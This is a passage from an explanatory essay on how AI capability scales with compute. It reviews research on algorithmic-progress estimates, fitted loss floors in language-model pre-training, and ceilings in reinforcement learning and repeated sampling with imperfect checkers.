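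Researchers often average each change's contribution over the possible orders, a method called Shapley values. Ho and colleagues used it to attribute 60% to 95% of the improvement in language models to greater scale. The method divides a joint gain fairly, but it doesn't show what either change would have achieved alone.

A steeper curve also makes old innovations look like new ones. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* supposes that developers switched to transformers in 2018 and then changed only the amount of compute. If the transformer's advantage over the LSTM had grown tenfold by 2025, Ho and colleagues' method would show a further tenfold gain from algorithms, even though the algorithms had not changed since 2018.

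The measured growth in efficiency therefore depends heavily on the baseline. Gundlach and colleagues consider a series of increasingly large mixture-of-experts transformers, in which only part of the network works on each token. Their efficiency grows by 63% a year relative to an LSTM, but they have a constant twofold advantage over ordinary transformers, so the growth rate against that baseline is zero.

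Much of the measured progress would not have happened if compute had stopped growing. Using figures from an earlier version of Gundlach and colleagues' paper, Forethought compares a 21,400× gain between 2017 and 2025 with a 155× gain for a developer who stayed at 10¹⁸ operations throughout. Nearly all of the 155× gain came from the switch to transformers.

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) gives an extreme example of this dependence. Economists often write an AI system's capability as A · T, where A is the quality of the algorithms and T is training compute. The paper considers min(A, T) · T instead, so better algorithms help only until A equals T. With compute fixed at 100, capability stops at 10,000 however good the algorithms become. Real progress is unlikely to be that rigid, but the formula shows how a compute shortage could be mistaken for a lack of new ideas.

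### Objections and later estimates

The weakest part of Gundlach and colleagues' argument is the extrapolation. Their LSTM runs used less than about 10¹⁷ operations, while the 3,360× figure applies at 1.3 × 10²² operations. A co-author of the 2024 study, writing for Epoch AI, calls this "heroically extrapolating out five orders of magnitude". Gundlach and colleagues found that a 25% change in the gap between the two exponents can put the total anywhere from 485× to 35,860×, even with the curve fixed to the measured loss at 10¹⁶ operations. Throughout that range, most of the gain still depends on scale. But few researchers have studied how best to scale LSTMs, and better settings could narrow the gap between the exponents.

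The share that depends on scale could also be an underestimate. Gundlach and colleagues assume that a mixture of experts always doubles efficiency, but Forethought cites one study that puts the gain at about 7× for 10²² operations and another that puts it at 20× for 10²⁰. Within each study, the gain grows with compute.

Another critic, Whitfill (2025), questions the original 22,000× estimate in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*. Whitfill points out that developers choose how much data to use partly according to how good their algorithms are. If better algorithms let some developers use less data, a statistical fit will underestimate the effect of data and overestimate algorithmic progress. Ho and colleagues' exponent for data is about 0.04, against 0.37 in experiments that kept the algorithm fixed. They divide by that exponent to get their rate of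 progress, so the rate could be about nine times too high.

Applying that correction to the whole estimate would reduce it from 22,000× to about 3×. This is less than the 7.9× that Gundlach and colleagues measured in small models, so the full correction is probably too large. Whitfill calls the correction a first pass and notes that the exponents could differ for other reasons. One reason may be that Ho and colleagues' main formula sets no minimum for the loss, which tends to make the fitted exponent smaller.

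A newer experiment separates the effect of data from that of model design and training. In *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, Patel and Han (2026) paired model recipes from 2019 to 2025 with public text collections from the same years. They trained the combinations with up to 10¹⁹ operations and tested them on ten fairly easy benchmarks. Better data gave a gain of 12.0×, and better recipes gave 3.7×. Together they gave 1.57× a year, or about 15× over six years, well below the 44× obtained by multiplying the separate gains. Noise in the test scores may explain part of the gap.

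Patel and Han caution that their models were too small to show gains that appear only at larger scale or with longer inputs. Careful filtering may also matter less for large models, which have the capacity to learn from poor text as well as good. Patel and Han think many newer recipes are valuable mainly because they make very large training runs possible, a benefit that a multiplier measured on small runs can't capture.

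Epoch AI's writer guesses that efficiency currently improves about 10× a year, with an 80% range of 2× to 50×. Over six years, 10× a year would be a million-fold gain, compared with Patel and Han's 15×. The guess also includes training after the initial stage of learning to predict text, but the gap is still too large to treat the yearly rate as a known constant. More data on existing models may not settle the rate soon. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) also found a very wide range of rates, and its data covered too little variation in compute to test whether progress depends on scale.

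### Whether any of this progress raised a ceiling

None of these estimates includes any progress from a higher ceiling, but their methods had little chance of detecting one. In Ho and colleagues' main formula, loss can fall to zero with enough compute, so every model has the same limit. Patel and Han compare how much compute different models need to reach the same score, which is possible only for scores that all the compared models can reach.

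Gundlach and colleagues checked for different floors. They allowed the fitted floor to take any value between 1.3 and 2.2, and it came out near 1.9 for the LSTM and for both transformers. But their fitted curve still gives a loss of about 4.8 for an LSTM trained with 10¹⁷ operations, which is so far above 1.9 that a small difference between the floors would barely have affected the results. If LSTMs level off at a slightly higher loss than transformers, then switching to transformers raised a ceiling as well as steepening the curve, and the switch's compute multiplier would have no finite value at losses below the LSTM's floor.

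## The floor under loss in language-model pre-training

Gundlach and colleagues' runs stayed too far above the fitted floor to show whether a new method lowers it. Experiments with a small, fixed amount of training text get much closer to a floor, and some have lowered that floor by changing the training method.

In pre-training, a language model learns to predict text. Its loss on one token is −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. A probability of 50% gives a loss of 0.69, and only a probability of 100% gives zero. Researchers report the average loss over text the model hasn't trained on. An average loss of 3.43 corresponds to the uncertainty of a choice among e^3.43, or about 31, equally likely tokens.

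In 2020 Kaplan and colleagues described how loss falls as the number of parameters N and the number of training tokens D grow. Mlodozeniec and Frei give their formula as

loss = (A_N / N^(α_N/α_D) + A_D / D)^α_D

With no constant term, the loss goes to zero if N and D both grow without end. Real text isn't perfectly predictable, so the formula must fail somewhere. Hoffmann and colleagues added a constant in 2022:

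loss = E + A / N^α + B / D^β

The second term is the loss added by the model's limited size, and the third is the loss added by limited data. If both N and D grow, the loss approaches E. If the data run out, a bigger model can shrink only the second term, so the loss levels off at the higher value E + B/D^β.

### What the constant might measure

E may reflect real unpredictability in text. Nobody can reliably guess the word after "My sister's name is". *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026) splits the loss of any model into two parts:

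loss = entropy of the text + excess error of the model

The entropy is the average loss of an ideal predictor that knows the true probability of every next token. The excess error is never negative, so no model can beat the entropy on average. If E equals the entropy, then E is a task limit, like perfect play in Hex.

Unlike Hex, language has no perfect player to compare a model with. As *A Theory for Emergence of Complex Skills in Language Models* (2023) points out, a model's loss alone doesn't show how much of it is entropy and how much is excess, and separating them requires human judgement. The entropy depends on how much of the text a predictor can see. *Deriving Neural Scaling Laws from the statistics of natural language* (2026) notes that seeing more of the earlier text can only lower the entropy of the next token. The last chapter of a detective novel is easier to predict for someone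 who has read the rest, so a model that can read further back has a lower floor.

A measured loss gives an upper limit for the entropy. *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models* (2026) reports that Moonshot AI's Kimi-K2-Base had the best loss among models that see 512 bytes of context, at 0.638 bits per byte. Extrapolating from released models gives an estimated floor of 0.593.

E could also reflect a limit of the training method. If a method never learns certain patterns, however large the model, the loss will level off above the entropy.

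A third possibility is that E comes from the curve fit. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024) reports a fitted floor for a task that has no actual floor. A sparse autoencoder is a network that rebuilds another model's internal values from a small number of active features. A large enough one can rebuild them perfectly, so the researchers expected no constant, but the curve fitted much worse without one. They suspect that part of what the network has to rebuild is close to random noise, and that the error on this part falls very slowly. In their tests, the exponent was about 0.04 for pure noise and 0.26 for values from a real model. A network 100 times as large would remove 70% of the error at an exponent of 0.26, but only 17% at 0.04. Error that shrinks this slowly can look like a constant, even though it would eventually disappear.

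Further experiments can separate some of these cases. If more compute takes a method's loss below its fitted floor, the floor was an artifact of the fit. If only a different method can get below it, with the same text and context, the floor was a limit of the method. A floor that many different methods approach but none gets below is more likely to be a limit of the task, particularly if it agrees with an estimate based on human predictions, though a later method could still get below it.

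### How well the data determine the constant

Leaving the constant out can distort the rest of the curve. *On the origin of neural scaling laws* (2026) compares fits with and without it for six models from the Pythia series. Omitting it changed the exponent by nearly a factor of two and the mean squared error by almost a factor of ten. Even when a good fit requires a constant, though, the fit may not determine the constant's value.

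Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining*, trained models of five sizes on four amounts of text and fitted several formulas to the 20 results. Extra data lowered the loss more for large models than for small ones, whereas Hoffmann and colleagues' formula implies the same reduction at every size. Two other formulas, Quanta and SoftQ, allow for this difference by combining the size and data terms before raising the result to a power.

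| Formula | Typical error of the fit | Floor from all 20 results | Floor without the five results at 400 million tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hoffmann and colleagues | 0.027 | 2.11 | 1.63 |
| Quanta | 0.013 | 0.23 | almost 0 |
| SoftQ | 0.008 | 0.31 | almost 0 |

SoftQ fits best, but a floor of 0.31 would mean that an ideal predictor is almost always sure of the next token, which is hard to believe. Within the range of the experiment, the lowest losses on the fitted SoftQ curve are about 2.9. All these floors are therefore long extrapolations that depend largely on which formula is fitted, like the ceilings fitted to Komodo's results.

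Hoffmann and colleagues' fit had problems too. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, found that the fitting routine had stopped too early and that the reported uncertainty ranges were implausibly narrow. Ranges that narrow would have required over 600,000 training runs, and Hoffmann's team had probably done fewer than 500. *Automated High-Precision Extraction and Forensic Verification of Data-Bearing Vector Figures* (2026) confirms that the published range for the exponent that governs the best model size was too narrow. A new fit to 115 points from the original figure gives a range more than forty times as wide.

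### Unlimited compute on 200 million tokens

The floor at a fixed amount of data is easier to study, because small experiments can get close to it. In *Pre-training under infinite compute*, Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025) asked how low the loss can go with limited text but unlimited compute. They cite estimates that the supply of web text grows by 3% a year while pre-training compute quadruples. To simulate a future shortage, they used only 200 million tokens of web text and trained models with 150 million to 1.4 billion parameters. The largest was 140 times the size that Hoffmann and colleagues' advice suggests for that much text.

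The researchers started with a standard recipe that trains on the same text several times. With too many passes, the loss on the training text kept falling but the loss on new text rose, because the model was memorising details that don't carry over. Larger models had the same problem. Even with the best number of passes for each size, the 1.4-billion-parameter model did worse than the 600-million-parameter one. The lowest loss on new text was 3.75. From these results alone, a developer might have concluded that more compute would not help without new text.

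The recipe used the customary amount of weight decay, a setting that pulls every parameter slightly towards zero at each training step and so discourages memorising. Kim and colleagues then tuned weight decay, the size of the training steps and the number of passes together for each model. The best weight decay for the two largest models was 3.2, or 32 times the usual 0.1. The loss now fell with every increase in size and followed

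loss = 0.05 / N^1.02 + 3.43

where N is in billions of parameters. By this formula, the largest model was only about 0.04 above the floor, so even an infinitely large one would hardly do better.

### Averaging separately trained models

Kim and colleagues next used the compute to train more models instead of larger ones. They trained K models on the same 200 million tokens, each with different random starting values and a different order of the text, and combined them into an ensemble by averaging their scores for each possible next token. The gap between the ensemble's loss and its own floor shrank roughly in proportion to 1/K.

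For ensembles of models with 300 million parameters each, the estimated floor was 3.34. Training each model with more passes over the text and less weight decay lowered it to 3.27. These settings make each model worse on its own but improve the ensemble's averaged predictions, possibly because the models differ more. Letting both the number and the size of the models grow gave an estimated floor of 3.17.

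| Recipe | Loss | Equally likely tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Standard recipe, best result | 3.75 | 43 |
| Ever larger single model, tuned weight decay | 3.43 (floor) | 31 |
| Ever more models of 300 million parameters | 3.34 (floor) | 28 |
| The same, with settings tuned for averaging | 3.27 (floor) | 26 |
| Ever more and ever larger models | 3.17 (floor) | 24 |

The floors are extrapolations, but some real systems have had a loss below the first one, 3.43. An ensemble of only three 300-million-parameter models was enough to get below it, and an ensemble of eight reached 3.32.

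The extra parameters don't seem to be the main reason. Kim and colleagues trained ten models together as one system, and it beat a single model by only 0.02. They refer to a theory by Allen-Zhu and Li in which the data contain several clues to the right answer. In this theory, a single model tends to rely on one clue, while models trained separately find different ones.

A single small model can also get below a loss of 3.43. Kim and colleagues had the eight models generate text, then trained a new 300-million-parameter model on a mixture of that text and the original 200 million tokens. Its loss was 3.36, compared with 3.57 for the best ordinary model of that size. Text from just one model, with a loss of 3.71, also helped. A new model of the same size reached 3.44 when it trained on equal parts of real and generated text. When it trained on generated text alone, its loss was 4.07, which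 is worse than the first model's.

The limit of 3.43 probably came from the training recipe. It can't have come from the task, because neither the task nor the human-written text had changed. In the previous section's terms, the new recipes raised a ceiling.

This conclusion depends on the 3.43 being roughly right. Kim and colleagues fitted the formula's three constants to just four model sizes. Repeating the runs with different random seeds moved the floor by at most 0.02, but that doesn't test whether the formula is right. The largest model also had an unusual shape, with 16 layers compared with 24 in the 600-million-parameter model, which the team noticed only after most of the experiments were finished. A better-shaped model might have had a lower loss, and the true floor of the single-model recipe might then be below 3.43. In that case, 3.43 would be a product of the fit rather than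 a limit of the method, and returns to compute would still continue past it.

### Larger amounts of data

Kim and colleagues estimated that the standard recipe would need 5.17 times as much text to reach the floor of 3.17, which is an extrapolation to infinite compute. It would need 3.75 times as much to match the best ensemble they trained, which had five models of 1.4 billion parameters each, and 2.09 times as much to match a single model of that size with tuned weight decay.

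The combined recipe kept an advantage of about five times when the comparison was repeated with 400 million, 800 million and 1.6 billion tokens. Curves fitted to each recipe's best loss at each amount of data gave similar results. All three had exponents of 0.23 to 0.24 and loss floors between 1.89 and 1.96.

If the floor is about 1.9 for every recipe, the standard recipe at 200 million tokens is 1.85 above it and the combined recipe is 1.27 above it. At an exponent of 0.235, the extra data needed to close that gap is

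(1.85 / 1.27)^(1/0.235) ≈ 5

The factor would be the same for any amount of data. The combined recipe therefore lowers the floor when the text is fixed and only compute grows, but only shifts the curve when the amount of text grows too. With unlimited text, all three recipes would reach about the same loss, which Kim and colleagues suggest could be the entropy of the text.

The shared floor of 1.9 is much less certain than the results at 200 million tokens. For the combined recipe, Kim and colleagues extrapolated first to infinitely many models, then to infinitely large ones, then to unlimited data, so they fitted each later curve to the floors of earlier ones. When Xu and colleagues fitted their formulas to Kim's single-model results in one step, they got a floor between 2.32 and 2.66.

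### Replications and rival methods

Xu and colleagues also repeated the weight-decay experiment with 100 to 400 million tokens and more conventionally shaped models. With 100 million tokens, the loss fell steadily as models grew, from 3.62 at 72 million parameters to 3.34 at 1.4 billion. The best weight decay for the largest model was 32 times the usual value at 100 million tokens and 8 times at 400 million. These findings support the earlier result, although the text came from the subset Kim and colleagues had prepared.

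They then added their own method, which also trains the model to predict the next token with some of the earlier ones hidden. This lowered the largest model's loss from 3.347 to 3.317, averaged over five runs. They estimate that, at 200 to 400 million tokens, the method helps as much as having about 1.3 times as much data. That estimate compares floors from two different formulas, so it is less reliable than the measured drop in loss.

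Diffusion language models learn to fill in hidden tokens instead of always predicting the next one, and earlier studies had found that they do better than ordinary models when text is scarce. Xu and colleagues reproduced this at 257 million parameters with the usual weight decay, where the diffusion model's loss was 3.60 and the ordinary model's was 3.88. With strong weight decay, the diffusion model's loss was 3.48 and the ordinary model's was 3.42. Most of the diffusion model's apparent advantage had therefore come from poor tuning of the ordinary model, though the ordinary model may not be better, because the diffusion figure is an upper bound on the true loss.

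Other researchers use compute to make more text. In *Data-efficient pre-training by scaling synthetic megadocs* (2026), Xu and colleagues report that having a model write more new versions of existing documents lowers the loss on web text. Q Labs runs a contest in which entrants get 100 million tokens and unlimited compute. In *NanoGPT Slowrun* (2026), it claims that an ensemble with 18 billion parameters in total matched a standard model trained on a billion tokens, ten times as many. Q Labs measured this itself, against its own baseline.

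These experiments are small. The largest used about one 150,000th of the 240 trillion tokens in the collection from which Kim and colleagues drew their text. They also tried some of their methods on Llama 3.2 3B, an existing model with 3 billion parameters, by training it further on mathematical text. An ensemble of eight copies trained on 4 billion tokens averaged 40.6% on three mathematics tests, compared with 39.2% for one model trained on 73 billion tokens with another team's settings. Much of the gain came from smaller batches and repeated passes over the text, which raised a single model's score from 30.6% to 35.8%. Strong weight decay, which had been crucial at 200 million tokens, didn't help here.

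None of the recipes has removed the floor at a fixed amount of data. Each additional model in an ensemble helps less than the one before, and the combined recipe still levels off at an estimated loss of 3.17. A better recipe might go lower, but 200 million tokens contain only limited evidence about how people write, so any method that learns from that text alone will presumably level off above the entropy.

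## Ceilings in reinforcement learning and at inference

A model that only learns to predict a fixed collection of text has limited evidence to learn from. It can get more by attempting problems and finding out which attempts succeeded. This is reinforcement learning, which developers use after pre-training to make models better at tasks such as mathematics and programming. It requires only a way to check the answer to each problem, not a written solution.

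### How training on checkable answers works

The training repeats four steps:

1. The model writes several attempts at one problem, each with its reasoning and a final answer.
2. A checking program compares each final answer with the known one. In the scheme that *Experience Augmented Policy Optimization for LLM Reasoning* (2026) describes, a match earns a reward of 1 and anything else earns 0.
3. The training program subtracts the group's average reward from the reward of each attempt.
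4. It adjusts the model's parameters so that the tokens in above-average attempts become more likely and those in below-average attempts become less likely.

If 4 of 16 attempts are right, the average reward is 0.25, so each right attempt counts +0.75 and each wrong one −0.25. If all 16 are wrong, every attempt counts zero and the model learns nothing from the problem.

This makes very hard problems nearly useless for training. If a model solves a problem once in 1,000 attempts, only 1.6% of groups of 16 attempts contain a right answer. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) suggests that this may keep a model within its existing abilities, because it has no successful attempts to learn from on the problems that most require new reasoning.

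The method also needs a reliable checker. Mathematics and programming have such checkers, but *SARL* (2026) points out that the need for one becomes a bottleneck in fields where the right answer is ambiguous.

### A sigmoid with a fitted ceiling

Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, used more than 400,000 GPU-hours to study how this training scales. (A GPU-hour is one graphics chip running for an hour.) Most of their experiments trained a model with 8 billion parameters on a collection of about 53,000 maths problems. They kept 1,000 of the problems out of training. After every 100 training steps, the model attempted each of these 16 times, and the team recorded the average share of right answers, or pass rate. They then fitted a sigmoid to the results:

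R = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid / C)^B)

Here R is the pass rate after C GPU-hours and R₀ is the pass rate at the start. A is the ceiling, C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half of the possible gain, and B is the steepness. This is the S-curve from the first section with a starting level added. For the team's final recipe, A was 0.61, C_mid was 2,542 GPU-hours and B was 1.92. The model would therefore make 79% of the possible gain by twice C_mid, 93% by four times C_mid and 98% by eight times C_mid.

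One large increase in the ceiling came from reducing rounding errors. One program generates the model's attempts and another updates the model, and rounding makes them calculate slightly different probabilities for the same token. The update depends on the ratio between those probabilities, so small differences can distort it. Computing the model's last layer at higher precision reduced the mismatch and raised the fitted ceiling, A, from 0.52 to 0.61. The lower ceiling was due to rounding errors, not to the problems or the model's size.

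The fitted ceiling also depended on the loss function, which in this kind of training is the formula that turns rewards into changes to the parameters. One common choice, DAPO, stops reinforcing a token once its probability has moved past a set threshold. Another, CISPO, only limits how much weight such a token gets. CISPO had a much higher fitted ceiling than DAPO, whose ceiling also depended on where the team set the threshold.

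Most other common adjustments changed how quickly the model approached the ceiling. These included different ways of averaging the loss, rescaling the rewards and discouraging long answers. For example, when some chips kept generating attempts while others updated the model, the model approached about the same ceiling much sooner. Some of the smaller adjustments also seemed to raise the ceiling a little when the team tested them separately, but three runs of the same recipe suggested a margin of error of about 0.02 in A.

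The team also tried giving the final recipe more room:

| Setting | Ceiling A | Midpoint C_mid, in GPU-hours | Steepness B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final recipe, 8 billion parameters | 0.610 | 2,542 | 1.92 |
| Longer reasoning (about 32,000 tokens instead of 14,000) | 0.645 | 11,272 | 1.89 |
| Larger batches (2,048 instead of 768) | 0.645 | 10,909 | 1.70 |
| Larger model (Llama 4 Scout) | 0.710 | 4,242 | 1.65 |

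Longer reasoning and larger batches slowed the early stages but raised the ceiling. A developer who compared them with the standard settings in short trials might have rejected both, as with the invented methods X and Y. The larger model passed the smaller one's performance using a sixth as much reinforcement-learning compute.

The ceilings are harder to attribute to single causes than the first comparisons suggest. When the team undid one change at a time in the final recipe, in runs of 16,000 GPU-hours, all the fitted ceilings were within the margin of error. Even undoing the precision fix made little difference to the 8-billion-parameter model, although the fix still helped Llama 4 Scout. The rounding errors probably do more damage with a fragile loss function, so a better loss function removes much of the benefit of higher precision. Gundlach and colleagues found a similar overlap between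 improvements in pre-training.

Some recipes never get near a ceiling because training breaks down first. The team's starting recipe became unstable after about 3,500 GPU-hours, when more than 10% of attempts were reaching the length limit. More compute then stopped helping because of the instability, not because performance had reached the ceiling of the fitted curve.

### The run of 100,000 GPU-hours

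The best evidence for the sigmoid is a single run of 100,000 GPU-hours with the larger batches. Khatri and colleagues fitted the curve to the data between 1,500 and 50,000 GPU-hours, and the second half of the run followed the prediction closely.

The fitted constants imply that the model had made 80% of its possible gain by 25,000 GPU-hours, 93% by 50,000 and 98% by 100,000. The last doubling added less than half as much as the one before. A constant gain per doubling would have been easy to distinguish from this curve. A very slow rise without a ceiling is harder to rule out, because the sigmoid predicts a gain of at most about 3 percentage points over that last doubling.

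The estimated ceiling again depended on the choice of formula. A power law with a constant term, fitted to the same first half, put the ceiling at 1.0 (a perfect score) when the fit left out the first 1,500 GPU-hours, and at 0.74 when it left out the first 5,000. The sigmoid gave 0.645 both times. The two formulas are nearly the same at high compute, so they disagreed because the power law fits the early part of the run badly. The run flattened near 0.65, so the sigmoid was the better forecast.

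The ceiling applies to one model, one recipe and one set of training problems, which the model went through repeatedly. It limits the pass rate on held-out problems of the same kind. In runs with small batches, scores on other tests stopped improving while that pass rate was still rising.

### How pre-training affects the ceiling

Shen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, studied how the ceiling depends on what the model learned before reinforcement learning. They trained small models on chess because using full-size language models would have been too expensive. The models first learned to predict the moves in human games, then to write out possible continuations before choosing a move. The last stage was reinforcement learning on chess puzzles, with a reward only if every move in the solution was right.

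The team could estimate ceilings only for its models with 20 million parameters, because the larger ones were still improving when training ended. The ten runs at that size started from models with different amounts of pre-training, and their fitted ceilings ranged from 0.12 to 0.47. Models with a lower pre-training loss had higher ceilings, and a straight line fitted to the results accounted for 90% of the variation in ceilings.

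In this experiment, a model that had levelled off at 0.12 could not have reached 0.47 with more reinforcement learning, but longer pre-training would probably have got it there. The relationship is strong for such a small sample, but ten runs at one model size don't show that it holds for large language models. Shen and colleagues estimate that finding the ceilings of their larger models would take about ten times as much compute per run.

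Their other results cover more models but provide less evidence about ceilings. Across 36 runs with 20 million to 680 million parameters, pre-training loss predicted the score after a given amount of reinforcement learning very well. Models that had trained on more games also improved faster. The team found the same pattern in a language model with a billion parameters, which they pre-trained mainly on mathematical text.

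These results suggest that developers should increase pre-training and reinforcement learning together. For the 20-million-parameter model, the best share of compute to use for reinforcement learning rose from 5% to 32% as the total budget grew. If pre-training loss has a floor, though, this way of raising the ceiling will eventually stop working too.

### Why the sigmoid fits, and what its upper level means

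Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, offer a theory of why reinforcement learning follows these curves. They treat solving a problem as two stages, in which the model first picks a strategy and then carries it out. Suppose the model picks a strategy that works with probability u. In the simplest version of the theory, training raises u at a rate proportional to

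[u(1 − u)]²

At u = 0.5 this is 0.0625, and at u = 0.1 or u = 0.9 it is 0.0081, about an eighth as much. Progress is slow both when working strategies are rare, because there is little success to reinforce, and when they are common, because few failures remain to learn from.

Over a limited range, a sigmoid in the logarithm of compute approximates the exact solution well, but so does a straight line, which has no ceiling. Cheng and colleagues therefore warn that the fitted upper level A may not equal the level that training would approach in the long run. The proof also relies on strong simplifying assumptions, including a single training problem and a fixed ability to carry out each strategy.

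Their experiments show how much the choice can matter. They trained Qwen3-14B-Base, a model with 14 billion parameters, for 200 steps and fitted both a sigmoid and a straight line to its test scores. The two fits were often almost indistinguishable. Training then continued to 350 steps, nearly doubling the compute. A model trained only on maths problems stayed closer to the straight line. Another, trained on the same problems plus 5,000 programming problems, levelled off on most of the tests, as the sigmoid predicted.

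The fitted ceilings were often unreliable. For the maths-only model on the standard test MATH500, the ceiling was 100% because the fit didn't allow anything higher. For the other model on a programming test, the same scores gave a ceiling of 48.5% when the team measured compute in GPU-hours and 38.0% when it counted training steps.

The fit to Khatri and colleagues' longest run is better supported because the run continued to about nine times the curve's midpoint. In several of Cheng and colleagues' fits, the midpoint was near the end of the data or beyond it, so the upper half of the curve was mostly or entirely extrapolated.

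### New abilities or more reliable ones

If reinforcement learning only makes a model more reliable at things it can already do, then the original model sets a ceiling that no amount of this training can pass. Researchers disagree about whether that is so. The usual measure is pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. If the model solves a problem with probability p on each attempt, its chance of solving it within k attempts is

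1 − (1 − p)^k

Training can raise pass@1 and lower pass@k at the same time. Suppose a test has two problems:

| | Chance per attempt, problem 1 | Chance per attempt, problem 2 | Pass@1 | Pass@1,024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 20% | 1% | 10.5% | almost 100% |
| After training | 90% | 0% | 45% | 50% |

The trained model is much better for someone who wants one answer, but it has lost the ability to solve the second problem.

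*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?* (Yue and colleagues, 2025) found this pattern in real models. The trained models did better when given a few attempts, but the original models caught up and often overtook them when given many. Yue and colleagues concluded that the training mostly makes a model more likely to use reasoning it could already produce.

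*ProRL* (Liu and colleagues, 2025) reached the opposite conclusion with longer training on a wider mixture of tasks. They trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters for about 2,000 steps, or 16,000 GPU-hours, and reported that it found solutions the original model could not find. The gains in pass@k were largest on tasks where the original model had rarely succeeded.

Wen and colleagues (2026) questioned the measure because a model given enough attempts can get the right answer by bad reasoning or luck. They therefore also checked whether the reasoning was correct, which can change the comparison. The problem is serious for the American competition AIME, a popular test in which every answer is a whole number from 0 to 999. Someone who made 1,024 random guesses at a question would have a 64% chance of getting the right answer at least once.

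Cheng and colleagues' own tests had mixed results. They gave each model 1,024 attempts per question and compared it before and after training:

| Test and model | Pass@1 before | Pass@1 after | Solved at least once before | Solved at least once after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BoxNet, Qwen, maths training | 3.8% | 9.9% | 34 of 100 | 51 of 100 |
| BoxNet, Gemma, maths training | 9.1% | 7.3% | 16 of 100 | 30 of 100 |
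| CodeContests, Qwen, maths and programming | 19.7% | 31.6% | 238 of 377 | 228 of 377 |

In BoxNet, the model must plan how to move boxes to their targets, and CodeContests is a set of programming problems. After maths training, Qwen solved 25 of the 30 AIME questions from 2024 at least once, down from 27, and 25 of those from 2025, up from 23. For three of the four questions behind these changes, the result depended on three or fewer correct attempts out of 1,024, so the AIME results could easily be due to chance.

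Some of the changes on individual problems are far too large to be chance. Gemma never solved one BoxNet problem in 1,024 attempts before training, but solved it 749 times afterwards. Qwen solved one programming problem 375 times before training and never afterwards, because every program it then wrote was too slow.

In chess, Shen and colleagues could see the probability the model gave each move. On easy puzzles, reinforcement learning mostly made correct moves that the model already preferred more likely. On harder ones, it sometimes raised a correct move from below 5% into the model's top three, but it also made wrong moves more likely. This may be why the larger models' pass@16 hardly changed. Extra compute often raised pass@16 more when used for pre-training than for reinforcement learning.

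None of these experiments can show that an ability is completely new. A language model gives every possible text a nonzero probability, and a model that fails a problem 1,024 times could still have a success rate of up to about 0.3% on it. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning* therefore uses a practical test. The boundary has moved if, given the same large number of attempts, the model solves problems after training that it did not solve before. Gemma passes that test on BoxNet. But Cheng and colleagues prove that a model could also pass it by using rare strategies more often, without acquiring any new ones.

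For returns to compute, the difference between a new ability and an extremely rare one may not matter much. If training cuts the number of attempts a model needs to find a solution from a million to two, it has removed a practical plateau. Good evidence supports the claim that this training often narrows the range of problems a model can solve, but the BoxNet results don't fit the stronger claim that the original model sets a fixed ceiling on what the trained model can do in 1,024 attempts.

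### Repeated sampling with a perfect checker

Developers can also use the extra attempts without further training. If a perfect checker is available, the model can keep trying until it succeeds. In *Large Language Monkeys*, Brown and colleagues (2024) tested this on a set of real software faults. DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct fixed 15.9% of them with one attempt each and 56% with 250. The best single-attempt system at the time fixed 43%.

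With a perfect checker, only problems that the model has no chance at all of solving are permanently out of reach. The cost depends on how rare success is:

| Chance of success per attempt | Attempts needed for a 50% chance of solving the problem |
|---|---|
| 10% | 7 |
| 1% | 69 |
| 0.1% | 693 |
| 0.01% | 6,931 |

A test usually contains problems from across this range. As the number of attempts grows, the model solves the easier problems first and then harder ones, so the number solved can keep rising slowly for a long time. Brown and colleagues found that it often rose roughly with the logarithm of the number of attempts, as attempts increased by up to 10,000-fold.

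Proofs in Lean are one of the few cases where the checker is nearly perfect, so further attempts at the Erdős problems could raise the number GPT-6 Astra solved, though at a high cost.

### Why an imperfect checker sets a ceiling

Most checkers make mistakes. Programmers often check code by running tests, and a wrong program can pass if the tests don't cover the cases it gets wrong. Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) argued in *Inference Scaling fLaws* that such mistakes put a ceiling on what repeated sampling can achieve, even with unlimited compute.

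Suppose a model's attempts are right with probability p. The checker accepts every right answer, but it also accepts a wrong one with probability f. The model submits the first answer that the checker accepts. The probability that this answer is right is

p / (p + (1 − p) · f)

The number of attempts doesn't appear in the formula. More attempts raise the chance that the checker accepts an answer, but not the chance that the accepted answer is right.

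If p is 10% and f is 5%, then 10% of attempts are right and accepted, and another 4.5% are wrong and accepted. An accepted answer is therefore right 10 / 14.5 = 69% of the time.

| Maximum number of attempts | Solved with a perfect checker | Solved when the checker accepts 5% of wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% |
| 10 | 65% | 55% |
| 100 | almost 100% | 69% |
| Unlimited | 100% | 69% |

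A model that is right 75% of the time on its first attempt would beat this one, however many attempts this one made. Improving the checker so that it accepted only 0.5% of wrong answers would raise the ceiling to 96%. The ceiling is a method limit, because the system can fail to submit a right answer that the model often finds.

The ceiling is much lower on harder problems. If p is 0.1% and f is still 5%, only 2% of accepted answers are right. As a system makes more attempts, the extra answers it submits come increasingly from problems like these. If a wrong answer does more harm than no answer, the system should eventually stop trying. Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan estimated that the best number of attempts can be below ten under realistic assumptions. They also found that wrong programs from weaker models passed the tests more often, so the models with the most to gain from repeated attempts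 had the lowest ceilings.

Without a checker, a system can use voting, which means submitting the answer that the model gives most often. Voting levels off too, because with many attempts it always settles on the model's most likely answer, which may be wrong. More attempts can't correct this kind of error, just as more playouts couldn't in Monte Carlo Go. Brown and colleagues found that voting and choosing answers with a second model trained to judge them both stopped helping after a few hundred attempts.

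### Ord's reading of gains from longer reasoning

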